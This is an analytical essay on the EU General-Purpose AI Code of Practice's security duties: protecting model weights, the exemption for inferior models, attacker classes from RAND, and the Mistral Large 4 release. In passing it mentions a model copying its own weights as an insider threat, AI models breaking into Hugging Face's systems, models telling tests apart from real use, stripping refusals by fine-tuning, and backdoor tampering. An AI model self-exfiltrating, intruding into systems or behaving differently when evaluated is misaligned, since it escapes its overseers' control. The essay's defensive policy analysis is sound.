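# Security mitigations required by the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

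## What the AI Act and the Code of Practice require

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook for companies that have to comply with the European Union's AI Act. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. A general-purpose AI model is trained on a large amount of data and can competently do many different kinds of task. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Two chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for every company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market (a "provider"). The third, on safety and security (below, "the Code"), is relevant only to the few providers of the most capable models. Part of it covers security mitigations, which are controls meant to stop outsiders, staff and the models themselves from copying, leaking or tampering with a model.

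### What a thief gets

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers until the model performs well. The finished numbers are the model's weights, which the Code calls "parameters". They are stored in computer files, and anyone who copies the files and has the necessary hardware can run the model.

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the provider's safeguards. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) lists, as examples of safety mitigations, filtering inputs and outputs, limiting access to vetted users, and training the model to refuse certain requests. Filters and user checks run on the provider's servers, so they don't apply to a copy running elsewhere. Refusal training changes the weights themselves, but whoever holds the weights can train them further until the model stops refusing. The Code mentions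 such "fine-tuning attacks" as one of the pressures that safety mitigations have to withstand. A thief may not need to retrain the model, because some providers keep a "helpful-only" version with few safeguards for testing, and that version could also be stolen.

A signatory (a provider that has signed the Code) can restrict, withdraw or recall a model on sale if its risks turn out to be unacceptable, but none of these measures affects a stolen copy. The harms at issue are the four "specified systemic risks" that every signatory has to assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; large-scale cyberattacks; manipulation of large populations or of powerful people; and loss of human control over the model. A provider's case that its model is safe enough to sell usually depends on the safeguards, so it holds only as long as the weights aren't stolen.

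### One clause in the Act

The security duty covers only general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, a model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). A provider can challenge this presumption by trying to show from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

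Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models in this class to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and, under point (d) of the first paragraph, ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The article does not define "adequate", list specific controls or describe the attacker that the protection should withstand.

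Two recitals, which explain the law's purpose and guide its interpretation but create no duties of their own, add a little detail. According to the European Commission's text of *Recital 114*, protection must be adequate whether the provider supplies the model by itself or inside a product. *Recital 115*, also in the Commission's text, lists the events to consider (accidental leakage, unauthorised release, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattack, unauthorised access and theft) and the things to secure (weights, algorithms, servers and data sets). It also gives broad means of securing them, such as security policies and controls on digital and physical access. All of this should be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks involved", which is hardly more specific than "adequate".

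A provider with only the Act would know roughly what to protect and against what kind of event, but not how much protection is enough. The Act does not specify, for example, whether the benchmark should be a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service, or how many employees may have access to the weights. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds a similar imbalance in how the Act and the Code treat malicious misuse. The Act gives it relatively little attention, while the Code has extensive requirements on misuse prevention and cybersecurity. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest statement to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

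### From "adequate" to Appendix 4

Security is the sixth of the Code's ten Commitments. Under Commitments 2 to 4, a signatory identifies its model's systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable, using criteria that it has written and justified in advance. Commitment 6 depends on that decision, because signatories undertake to protect the model and its physical infrastructure throughout the model's lifecycle so that the systemic risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft are acceptable.

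Under the Code, protection is thus "adequate" if it keeps a risk acceptable. This standard is still flexible, since the signatory sets the criteria. But the signatory must put those criteria in writing and give them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, which goes further than Article 55 alone. The Code addresses the remaining concerns raised in recital 115 elsewhere. Commitment 5, on safety mitigations, covers circumvention of safety measures, and the definition of an insider threat includes accidental leakage.

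Two Measures put Commitment 6 into practice:

- Measure 6.1 is to set a goal. The signatory defines a "Security Goal", which specifies the attackers its security must withstand, and these have to include certain outside attackers and insiders whom the Code defines.
- Measure 6.2 is to meet the goal. The signatory implements appropriate security mitigations, "including the security mitigations pursuant to Appendix 4", and may phase them in as the model becomes more capable.

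The Code's glossary defines "including" as introducing a set that is the minimum required and is not exhaustive, so signatories may need more than the controls in Appendix 4. If a signatory's Security Goal names attackers who could get past everything in the appendix, the signatory has to add controls until the goal is met. Commitment 6 has no concession for small companies, although other parts of the Code do (on the level of detail in reports, for instance) and the opening recitals include a general remark that simplified compliance should be possible. Commitment 6 does exempt any model less capable than one whose weights are already free to download.

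Appendix 4 has five parts, with 25 objectives between them.

| Part of Appendix 4 | Objectives | What the listed measures consist of |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 General security mitigations | 4 | Identity and access management on the company network, email filtering, policies on removable media, software updates |
| 4.2 Protection of unreleased model parameters | 6 | A register of every stored copy, alerts on copying to unmanaged devices, encryption in transit and in storage, decryption only into temporary memory, protected hardware during use, restricted entry to data centres |
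| 4.3 Hardening interface-access to unreleased model parameters | 4 | Explicit authorisation of people and software, security review of interfaces, limits on output rates, few people with unrestricted access |
| 4.4 Insider threats | 4 | Background checks, staff training, sandboxes (isolated environments) around models, checks of training data for tampering |
| 4.5 Security assurance | 7 | External reviews, simulated attacks, rewards for people who report flaws, integrity tests of staff, reporting channels, intrusion detection, a response team |

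"Unreleased" weights are those that the public cannot download. The term covers models still in development and models that customers use through an online service, so it includes most of the best-known commercial models.

Each of the 25 entries states a result to achieve (the mitigation objective), followed by the word "through" and a control marked "(a)" (the listed measure). For example, the objective of the third entry in part 4.2 is to prevent unauthorised access to the weights during transport and at rest. The listed measure is encryption with at least 256-bit security, with the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip inside a computer that stores cryptographic keys. A provider may replace the listed measure but must still achieve the objective. If it instead keeps its keys in a separate tamper-resistant device that serves a whole data centre, it has to explain to the AI Office how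 this arrangement achieves the same objective.

Only two of the listed measures set a quantity that an inspector could check. One requires 256-bit encryption, and the other requires a review at least every six months of who and what has access to the weights. Where the other measures mention frequency, they use "regular", "frequent" or "periodic" without giving figures. Five of the measures, including protected hardware for weights in use and external security reviews, are also qualified by the words "as appropriate".

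### "Appropriate", "best practice" and "state of the art"

These words look like filler, but Samwald and colleagues give each a definition, and together the definitions form a ladder.

"Best practice" is what providers of systemic-risk models accept, at a given time, as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A measure is "state of the art" if it is more advanced than best practice and draws on the latest relevant work in research, technology and governance. "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A signatory may do this through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative than either.

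The Code's definition of "appropriate", read alone, would let a signatory follow common industry practice whenever that is good enough, but in the opening recitals signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced technique can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. It is hard to show conclusively that a determined group could not steal a file. However, the recitals also include a principle of proportionality to the risk, and Measure 6.2 itself requires only "appropriate" security, whereas Measure 3.2 requires model evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art". A provider could therefore argue in good faith that a model posing moderate risk needs only moderate security. It would have to keep its reasons on file, because signatories must be able to give the AI Office their justification for any best practice, state-of-the-art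 or more innovative measure they rely on.

Under the Code's definition, a precaution is best practice only if AI providers, the companies being regulated, accept it as such. A precaution that banks or weapons laboratories take for granted doesn't count until AI providers accept it, and if all of them are lax, the standard will be lax too. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, makes a similar but broader complaint that the AI Office relies for enforcement on definitions it has little power over and that providers partly fill in with their own criteria. I think the problem is smaller for security than for safety testing, because Appendix 4 names specific controls and the definition of "state of the art" doesn't depend on what the companies accept.

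### Legal status, dates and signatories

Signing the Code is voluntary, but every provider of a systemic-risk model must comply with Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act. A provider that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

Signing the Code gives providers a recognised way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for that purpose. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories also have a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. However, Samwald and colleagues write in the Code's objectives that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. The Act also ranks the Code below a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard requested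 by the Commission. Complying with such a standard creates a presumption of conformity with the duties it covers, whereas providers may rely on a code only until a standard appears. A signatory could therefore carry out all 25 listed measures and still be found to have inadequate protection, most likely because its Security Goal left out an attacker it should have expected.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts a year later (IDPC, the Maltese data protection authority, *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, mainly postponed the rules for high-risk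 AI systems, which are a separate category. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes the Act's core requirements as unchanged.

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta was not on the list. The Commission added that xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this chapter is optional for providers that neither develop a systemic-risk model nor intend to, so some of the 21 may not have signed it.

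The AI Office began to use its powers within a month of gaining them. It can demand documents under Article 91 of the Act, run its own evaluations under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. The Commission has not named the recipients. One set of questions concerned safety and security, including how providers protect their models against physical, human and AI-related risks.

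## Deciding whether a model is covered, and from when until when

Commitment 6 applies to individual models, so a provider may have a duty under it for its newest model but not for an older one. The provider has to check whether each model is a systemic-risk model, whether the duty has begun, whether the exemption applies and whether the duty has ended.

### Is it a systemic-risk model?

To be covered, a model must first be general-purpose. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, as summarised in BCLP's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* (2025), this means that its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. The presumption of systemic risk starts at 10^25 operations. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* describes the count as cumulative,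 so training after the main run adds to the total. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model reaches the 10^25 threshold or they expect it to.

A company that adapts someone else's model rarely becomes a provider itself. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), it becomes one only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, and its duties then cover only the modification. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25 operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

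Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* calls these guidelines non-binding. They carry more weight for signatories, who recognise in the Code's recitals that its terms should follow AI Office guidance.

### When protection has to start

Signatories commit to protecting a model "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development before the model goes on sale, according to the Code's opening recital. Under the guidelines, as quoted by PPC Land, the lifecycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run", the long first stage in which a model learns from bulk data.

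On the first day of the training run, the weights are close to random numbers and not worth stealing. They gain value as training goes on, and a thief who takes a late checkpoint (a saved intermediate copy) gets most of the finished model. The Code therefore lets signatories strengthen security in stages as capabilities grow.

A model halfway through training may not yet have used 10^25 operations, so on a strict reading the presumption of systemic risk does not apply to it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* addresses the parallel question for general-purpose models, stating that once a model qualifies, the duties apply from the start of pre-training. A provider cannot protect a checkpoint retroactively, so it has to decide before training begins, based on its planned compute, whether the model will be covered.

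The duty to secure a model begins before the related documents are due. Signatories must confirm their Framework, which describes their general approach to risk management, within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. Because they have two weeks to notify, a first-time signatory could go six weeks without a confirmed Framework after it first expects to cross the threshold. The Model Report, which contains the Security Goal for the particular model, is due only before market placement. So for months of training, the AI Office may know little about how well a model is protected unless it asks.

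### Models that never leave the company

The Act's duties fall on companies that place a model on the market, but a developer might train a model and use it only for its own research. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies cannot assume such models are out of scope. She starts from the July 2026 break-in, in which OpenAI's models got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in.

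The legal argument can draw on recital 97 of the Act, under which a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a product that the provider sells. The recital excludes a model used for purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes the code for a company's commercial models, or generates their training data, is arguably essential to a product. The counterargument is that recitals create no duties and that "essential", read this broadly, would cover nearly every internal tool. The case for coverage looks strong for an in-house model that helps produce the next commercial one, and weak for a prototype that nothing else depends on.

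Signatories have less room for this debate because the Code's definition of "model" has no market condition and its definition of "use" includes use by the signatory itself. Under Measure 4.2, signatories commit to proceed with development, use or sale only if the systemic risks are acceptable. Under this wording, an unsold model falls within Commitment 6. But signatories rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance with the Act, so failing to protect a model that the Act does not cover would probably have no consequence under the Act.

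The dispute over purely internal use is also limited to models that come from a separate pre-training run and have no version on sale. Orrick notes that anything the original provider develops from the same pre-training run, before or after market placement, is part of the same model's lifecycle and not a new model. An in-house version of a commercial model, such as one with its safeguards removed for testing, is therefore already covered.

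### The exemption for inferior models

A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model whose weights the public can download. This is presumably because a thief who stole the exempt model would gain nothing more capable than what they could already download.

To be exempt, a model must be inferior to a single open model, so one that only equals the best open model is still covered. A provider also can't point to one open model that is better at biology and another that is better at hacking. Under the glossary, each side of the comparison is a single version, so a provider with a public version and a helpful-only version needs a separate comparison for each. The glossary also defines "model" as a systemic-risk model, so on a literal reading the open model has to be a systemic-risk model too, which outsiders can't always establish.

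The Code does not specify which capabilities count. An appendix on sources of risk lists 14, from offensive hacking to the control of physical systems, but the exemption doesn't refer to it. "Inferior" could mean lower on an overall average, lower on everything, or lower on the capabilities behind the specified systemic risks. An average is convenient but could hide the skill that a thief wants. Requiring inferiority on everything would keep a model in scope even if it were better only at something unrelated to those risks, such as writing poetry. The last reading fits best with the Code's rule of interpretation, under which every Commitment serves to assess and mitigate systemic risk.

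The exemption also doesn't name a test, and published scores can mislead badly. The Tom's Hardware article *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reproduces results from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, whose Cyber Index averages three tests of security skills. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra scored 33, against 56 for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, an open model from Xiaomi. Astra is "inferior" by that measure, but it had declined some of the tasks and scored 0% on one of the three tests. On another, it beat MiMo by 37% to 26%. Someone who stole the weights could train the model to stop refusing. A fair comparison would use versions that don't refuse and would get the best performance from each, as the Code already requires for evaluations of systemic risk.

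The capabilities of an open model can also change after release. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that capability gains increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can apply some of these techniques. If someone posts an improved version for download, it becomes a possible comparator, but a version kept private presumably doesn't count.

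The exemption is harder to apply to leaked weights. If a thief posts a leading model's weights on a file-sharing network, anyone can download them, and the exemption does not require the developer's consent. On this reading, one company's breach would free every provider of a weaker model from the duty. It might also free the company that was breached, because the duty for a model ends once its own weights are publicly available. Exempting weaker models has some logic, since a thief who can download the leaked model has little reason to steal a weaker one. However, Commitment 6 is partly meant to prevent "unauthorised releases", so it would be odd if such a release ended the duty. Until the AI Office clarifies this, a cautious provider would count weights as publicly available only if their developer published them deliberately.

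The Code also lets a signatory treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The signatory can then skip some outside evaluation and publication, but must still protect the model's weights.

| | Exemption from Commitment 6 | "Similarly safe or safer" status |
|---|---|---|
| Comparator | Any one downloadable model | A reference model that the signatory knows well and that either was on the market before the Code or has passed a full risk assessment |
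| Result needed | Inferior capabilities | Equal or lower benchmark scores, with no other sign of materially higher risk |
| Test | None specified | Light-weight benchmarks that are at least state of the art |
| Scope | The whole model version | One systemic risk at a time |
| Effect | No security mitigations under the Code | Less outside evaluation and publication; Commitment 6 still applies |
| If the comparison later fails | No grace period | Six months to find another reference model or comply in full |

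The difference makes sense, because "similarly safe" takes account of a model's safeguards, which no longer protect it once it is stolen. The arrangements for checking are harder to defend, because Measure 7.3 requires signatories to justify "similarly safe" status in the Model Report but has no matching requirement for the security exemption. Signatories keep track of their key decisions on risk, so they should have a record of their reasoning for the exemption, but the AI Office may not see that record until it asks for it.

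### Whether the Code can exempt what the Act does not

Article 55 contains no exception for models that are less capable than open ones, and a voluntary code cannot amend a regulation. The exemption can therefore be sound only as an interpretation of the word "adequate". On that reading, protection should match the risk, and because the theft of an inferior model adds hardly any systemic risk, very little protection against theft is adequate.

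That argument is persuasive about theft but weaker about the rest of the article. The article requires "an adequate level" of protection, which is hard to read as none, and the duty extends to physical infrastructure. Tampering is a bigger difficulty, because an ageing model may still serve millions of people, and an employee who alters its weights to plant a hidden behaviour can harm them even if better models are free to download. The exemption removes Appendix 4's measures against sabotage as well as those against theft.

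The Commission and the AI Board have judged the Code adequate as a whole, so the AI Office would find it awkward to penalise a signatory for using the exemption as written. A court would be freer to disagree. A provider that relies on the exemption would be wise to keep ordinary company security in place. This costs a large developer little, because its exempt models probably share networks, staff and data centres with newer models that are covered. The exemption saves substantial money mainly for a company whose best model is less capable than the open ones. A provider that hasn't signed the Code can't invoke the exemption, but it could make the same argument about "adequate" directly to the Commission.

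### When the duty ends

Signatories must protect a model until they securely delete its weights or its weights become publicly available for download. The Code's monitoring of a model on the market stops when the provider retires it, but the security duty continues. The Code doesn't define "securely deleted". The term presumably covers backups and copies held by cloud companies or outside evaluators, so one forgotten copy could extend the duty for years.

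Public release ends the duty only for the version released, because each version has its own weights and publishing one set does not reveal the others. A stronger checkpoint or a variant for selected customers therefore remains worth stealing. Weaker versions usually then qualify for the exemption, because the released version is a downloadable model that outperforms them.

The argument for ending the security requirements once a model's weights are published is that nothing is left to steal. Encrypting a file that anyone can download would be pointless, and continuing the requirements would penalise companies that publish their models. The argument against is that release may itself be dangerous, because the provider has no more control over a downloaded copy than over a stolen one. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use,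 so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment. A developer that discovers such a capability after publishing the weights has few options.

This objection is serious, but stronger security would not answer it. Other Commitments have to address the decision to publish. Signatories may release a model only if they have found its systemic risks acceptable, and their safety mitigations must take the release strategy into account. The Code's examples of such mitigations include withholding the weights from public download at first. If a signatory wrongly judges the risks acceptable and publishes the weights, Commitment 6 provides no further protection.

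### Mistral Large 4

The French company Mistral, which has signed the Code of Practice, published a model with about a trillion parameters in October 2026 that is a test case for most of these rules. Mistral opened a preview on 6 October, available only through an online interface, and promised the weights for the end of the month. *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave the date for the weights as 27 October, but they appeared on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

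It is unclear whether the duty ever applied. News.at could not tell from Mistral's documents how the company had classified the model. The number of parameters alone doesn't settle the matter, because training compute also depends on the amount of training data. A common rule of thumb estimates compute as six operations per active parameter for each training token (a word or part of a word). Large 4 uses roughly 50 billion of its parameters at a time, so it would cross 10^25 operations at about 33 trillion tokens.

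If the model is a systemic-risk model, the duty began with pre-training and covered the 23 days of the preview, unless the exemption applied. Tom's Hardware gives scores for the preview and for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which was the strongest open model on the firm's general index. Both general scores come from the same edition of that index.

| Artificial Analysis test | Large 4 preview | MiMo-V2.6-Pro |
|---|---|---|
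| Intelligence Index v4.3.2 (general ability) | 38 | 46 |
| Cyber Index (average of the three tests below) | 50 | 56 |
| CWE-Bench | 51% | 63% |
| DeepsecBench | 16% | 26% |
| CyberGym-E2E | 82% | 79% |

The preview is plainly inferior on general ability, where four other open models also beat it. It also loses on the average of the cyber tests, but it wins on CyberGym-E2E, which tests whether a model can find, reproduce and patch real software flaws. A provider would therefore claim the exemption if it went by averages, but not if it required inferiority on every risk-relevant test. Requiring inferiority on every test is safer, because cyber offence is one of the four specified systemic risks and these scores don't measure the other three. Mistral's chief executive also described the model as "above the Chinese models on certain aspects, including cyber", which would count against a claim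 of inferiority.

The release also left open whether Mistral must still protect its unreleased versions. Mistral published an improved version, trained for three weeks longer than the one it had previewed. The new version is far better at coding: *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a rise from 28% to 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. On CyberGym-E2E, however, it scored 79%, three points below the preview. The gap may be noise, but Mistral can't use that test to show that the old checkpoint is inferior to the released one. Deleting the checkpoint would be the simplest way to end any remaining duty. Deletion wouldn't be practical for the specialised variant that, according to news.at, Mistral offers to selected partners such as Orange Cyberdefense. If that variant's weights stay private and it is better at hacking than the released model,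 it remains covered.

### How soon an ageing model drops out

Most closed models are ahead of the open ones at launch, so they become exempt only later. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models trail by about four months. If that estimate holds, a closed model that leads the field at its launch in January would be matched by an open model in May and become exempt as soon as an open model surpassed it. If the provider kept the model in service for a year, the security duty would apply for roughly the first four months and lapse for the other eight.

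A provider should not plan on that schedule, because the estimate describes the gap between leading models in general, while the exemption requires a particular open model to beat a particular version of a closed one. Providers also keep training their models after launch, and each improved version needs a new comparison. An update can bring an exempt model back into scope, and the Code gives its provider no transition period to restore the controls.

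The gap may also differ from one risk to another. Bengio and colleagues describe capabilities as "jagged", with leading systems excelling at some hard tasks and failing at easier ones. An open developer might, for instance, filter dangerous biology out of its training data, another safety mitigation the Code suggests. Its model could score higher than an older closed one on a general index but be less useful for building a weapon. Stealing the closed model's weights would then still give a thief capabilities that no downloadable model provides. To rule that out, a provider would have to test both models, without refusals, on each of the four specified risks.

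## Choosing the attackers to defend against

Under Measure 6.1, a signatory writes a Security Goal that specifies which attackers its security has to stop. The goal must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors", and the signatory must take into account at least the current and expected capabilities of its models. The Code's glossary defines outsiders and insiders but not "other expected threat actors". The signatory must explain to the AI Office in the Model Report how its controls meet the goal.

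### Outsiders and insiders

The non-state external threat is a group roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals. According to Samwald and colleagues, it spends several months and up to EUR 1 million on a single operation. It starts with major attack infrastructure, such as servers and malware from earlier operations, but no access to the target.

An insider threat is a hostile operation by people, AI models or AI systems with access to sensitive resources. The Code's examples include senior managers, senior researchers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, and a model that copies its own weights out of storage. Accidental leakage also counts, so the Security Goal should cover careless engineers as well as malicious ones.

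The Code's definition of insiders sets no limit on their money or skill and doesn't exclude state actors. If a foreign intelligence service gets an agent hired as an engineer, that agent is an insider. The Code mentions industrial espionage only as an example, though a provider could object that it narrows the definition. Read literally, the Code requires every signatory to defend against at least this use of insiders for state espionage, even if the signatory's security goal doesn't mention states.

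The two kinds of attacker can also work together. The outside group must start without access, but the definition doesn't rule out bribing an engineer later. A provider that tests its defences separately against outsiders without inside help and insiders without hacking skills could miss this combination.

### RAND's five classes of attacker

The Code names one security guide, RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, as an example of guidance that signatories can compare their security with. RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for the guide, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government information security specialists (RAND, 2024). The guide sorts attacks into five "operational capacity" classes, OC1 to OC5, by the resources behind them.

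| Class | People | Time | Budget, up to | Starting position | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure | Famous criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists; also insiders |
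| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

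Each class has a matching security level. Security Level 3 (SL3) is the protection needed against OC3, SL4 against OC4, and so on.

To decide what each level should contain, RAND listed 38 ways of stealing weights and asked experts how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each one. The scores run from 1 (a chance of up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%) and assume that the target is an average technology company with only basic security. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights.

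| Method of attack | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using a single unknown software flaw | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Drawing on a large supply of unknown flaws | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Bribing an employee | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting a spy hired | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Evading physical access controls | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Nine of the 38 methods score 1 for OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, although RAND counts eight in its text. Six of the nine involve people or buildings, such as planted job candidates and armed break-ins. These methods are the main difference between defending against criminals and against states.

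RAND assigned each defence to the lowest security level at which the attacker scores above 1 for the attack method that the defence counters. SL3 can therefore omit a defence against a method that gives OC3 attackers, say, a 15% chance of success against a poorly defended company. RAND softened this rule by revising the levels with its experts, but an OC3 attacker may still have some chance against a system that is "secure against OC3".

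### The Code's outsider beside OC3

The Code's definition of non-state external threats is RAND's OC3 category with small changes. RAND also puts insiders in OC3, but the Code defines them separately and more broadly.

| Element | RAND's OC3 | The Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | Anyone with these resources | Non-state actors only |
| Skill | Up to roughly ten experienced professionals | Roughly ten experienced professionals |
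| Time | Several months | Several months |
| Budget | Up to $1 million | Up to EUR 1 million |
| Infrastructure | Major, already in place | Major, already in place |
| Outsider's access at the start | None | None |
| Insider's resources | Significantly less than the outside group's | No limit |
| AI models and accidents as insider threats | Not mentioned | Included |

The change of currency gives the attacker a slightly larger budget, since a euro was worth more than a dollar when the Code appeared. The restriction to non-state actors matters more. RAND classifies operations by capability and names groups only as examples, so a small country's ten-person hacking team is OC3. The Code's non-state category excludes that team, so a signatory has to include it only if it is an "expected" attacker. Most controls that stop a criminal group of the same size should also stop this team, unless it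 can use state powers such as wiretapping.

The budget cap leaves out some private attackers too. A rival company with thirty specialists and EUR 5 million is not a state, but it has more resources than the outside attacker defined in the Code. It might consider the money well spent, because training a model can cost far more. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A provider that expects such attackers has to add them to its goal as "other expected threat actors".

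### What changed after the third draft

The drafters once planned to use RAND's levels directly. The security commitment in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) set SL3 as the minimum and pointed to higher levels for models that pose greater risks.

The final Code mentions RAND only in Measure 7.3, under which signatories report how far their controls align with international standards or guidance such as RAND's. The drafters kept the description of the OC3 outsider but moved it to the glossary and removed the OC3 label. They also dropped the reference to higher levels, so a signatory whose models need more protection than SL3 has only the phrase "other expected threat actors" as guidance on which further attackers to defend against.

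There is a good case for dropping the levels. RAND itself writes that they "are not meant to be used as a standard" and calls its lists of controls preliminary. If the Code had adopted the levels, a 2024 report by a private American organisation would have set a minimum for compliance with EU law. The drafters were also moving away from fixed yardsticks. Oliver and colleagues left out key performance indicators and warned readers not to expect any in the final version.

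One argument against the final wording is that the same draft's principles call for measures that are specific and hard to circumvent, and a numbered level is easier to check than an open category. RAND argues that a purely internal approach is risky because one security team's idiosyncratic view could affect people far beyond the company. The final wording lets two providers with equally capable models choose different attackers to defend against, and neither has to say which level it is aiming for. This matters less for ordinary criminals, because the glossary keeps the OC3 outsider. It matters more for the strongest models, because the Code no longer names any level above the minimum.

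Companies can still use the levels in their own frameworks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, offers a template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which includes an August 2025 version that follows the final Code. That version summarises the security requirement as protection "against threat actors", without naming any, but it also requires SL3 before a company develops a model that reaches a certain level of hacking ability. METR cautions that the Code doesn't prescribe this arrangement and that the controls may be insufficient.

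Companies should take care with guides that predate the final text. For instance, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compares company practice with the third draft, which still had SL3 as its minimum.

### Evidence of theft

The attackers a provider should expect depend partly on past incidents. The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, found no publicly confirmed theft of a leading model's weights as of December 2025. It also cited research suggesting that data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers.

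RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and perhaps a second, of a model that was among the most capable at the time. It cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Meta had been sharing its weights with approved researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of an early customer. Neither company's own staff seems to have been responsible, so a provider that counts only its employees as insiders would have missed both routes. The Code's definition of insiders covers both because it depends on access to sensitive resources, not on employment.

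The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none has happened, because a thief who runs a stolen model privately has no reason to announce it. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public, and most long-running intrusions of this kind go undiscovered for years. However, the weights of a leading model can take up terabytes, and RAND notes that such large files make unauthorised copying easier to detect. It would be surprising if thefts were common and no provider had noticed, but much less so if one careful thief had succeeded.

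There is plenty of evidence that states have the means. American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, according to press reports cited by RAND, and North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million on such operations. Intruders have breached American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, all of which had invested heavily in security. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

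These figures show what states can do, but not that they are trying to steal AI models. RAND's experts disagreed more about OC4 and OC5 than about weaker attackers. They disagreed most about physical break-ins, supply chains, wiretaps and human spies, which include many of the methods that distinguish states from criminals. A provider that adds states to its security goal therefore relies on less settled evidence than one that adds criminals.

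### Whether the strongest models bring in states

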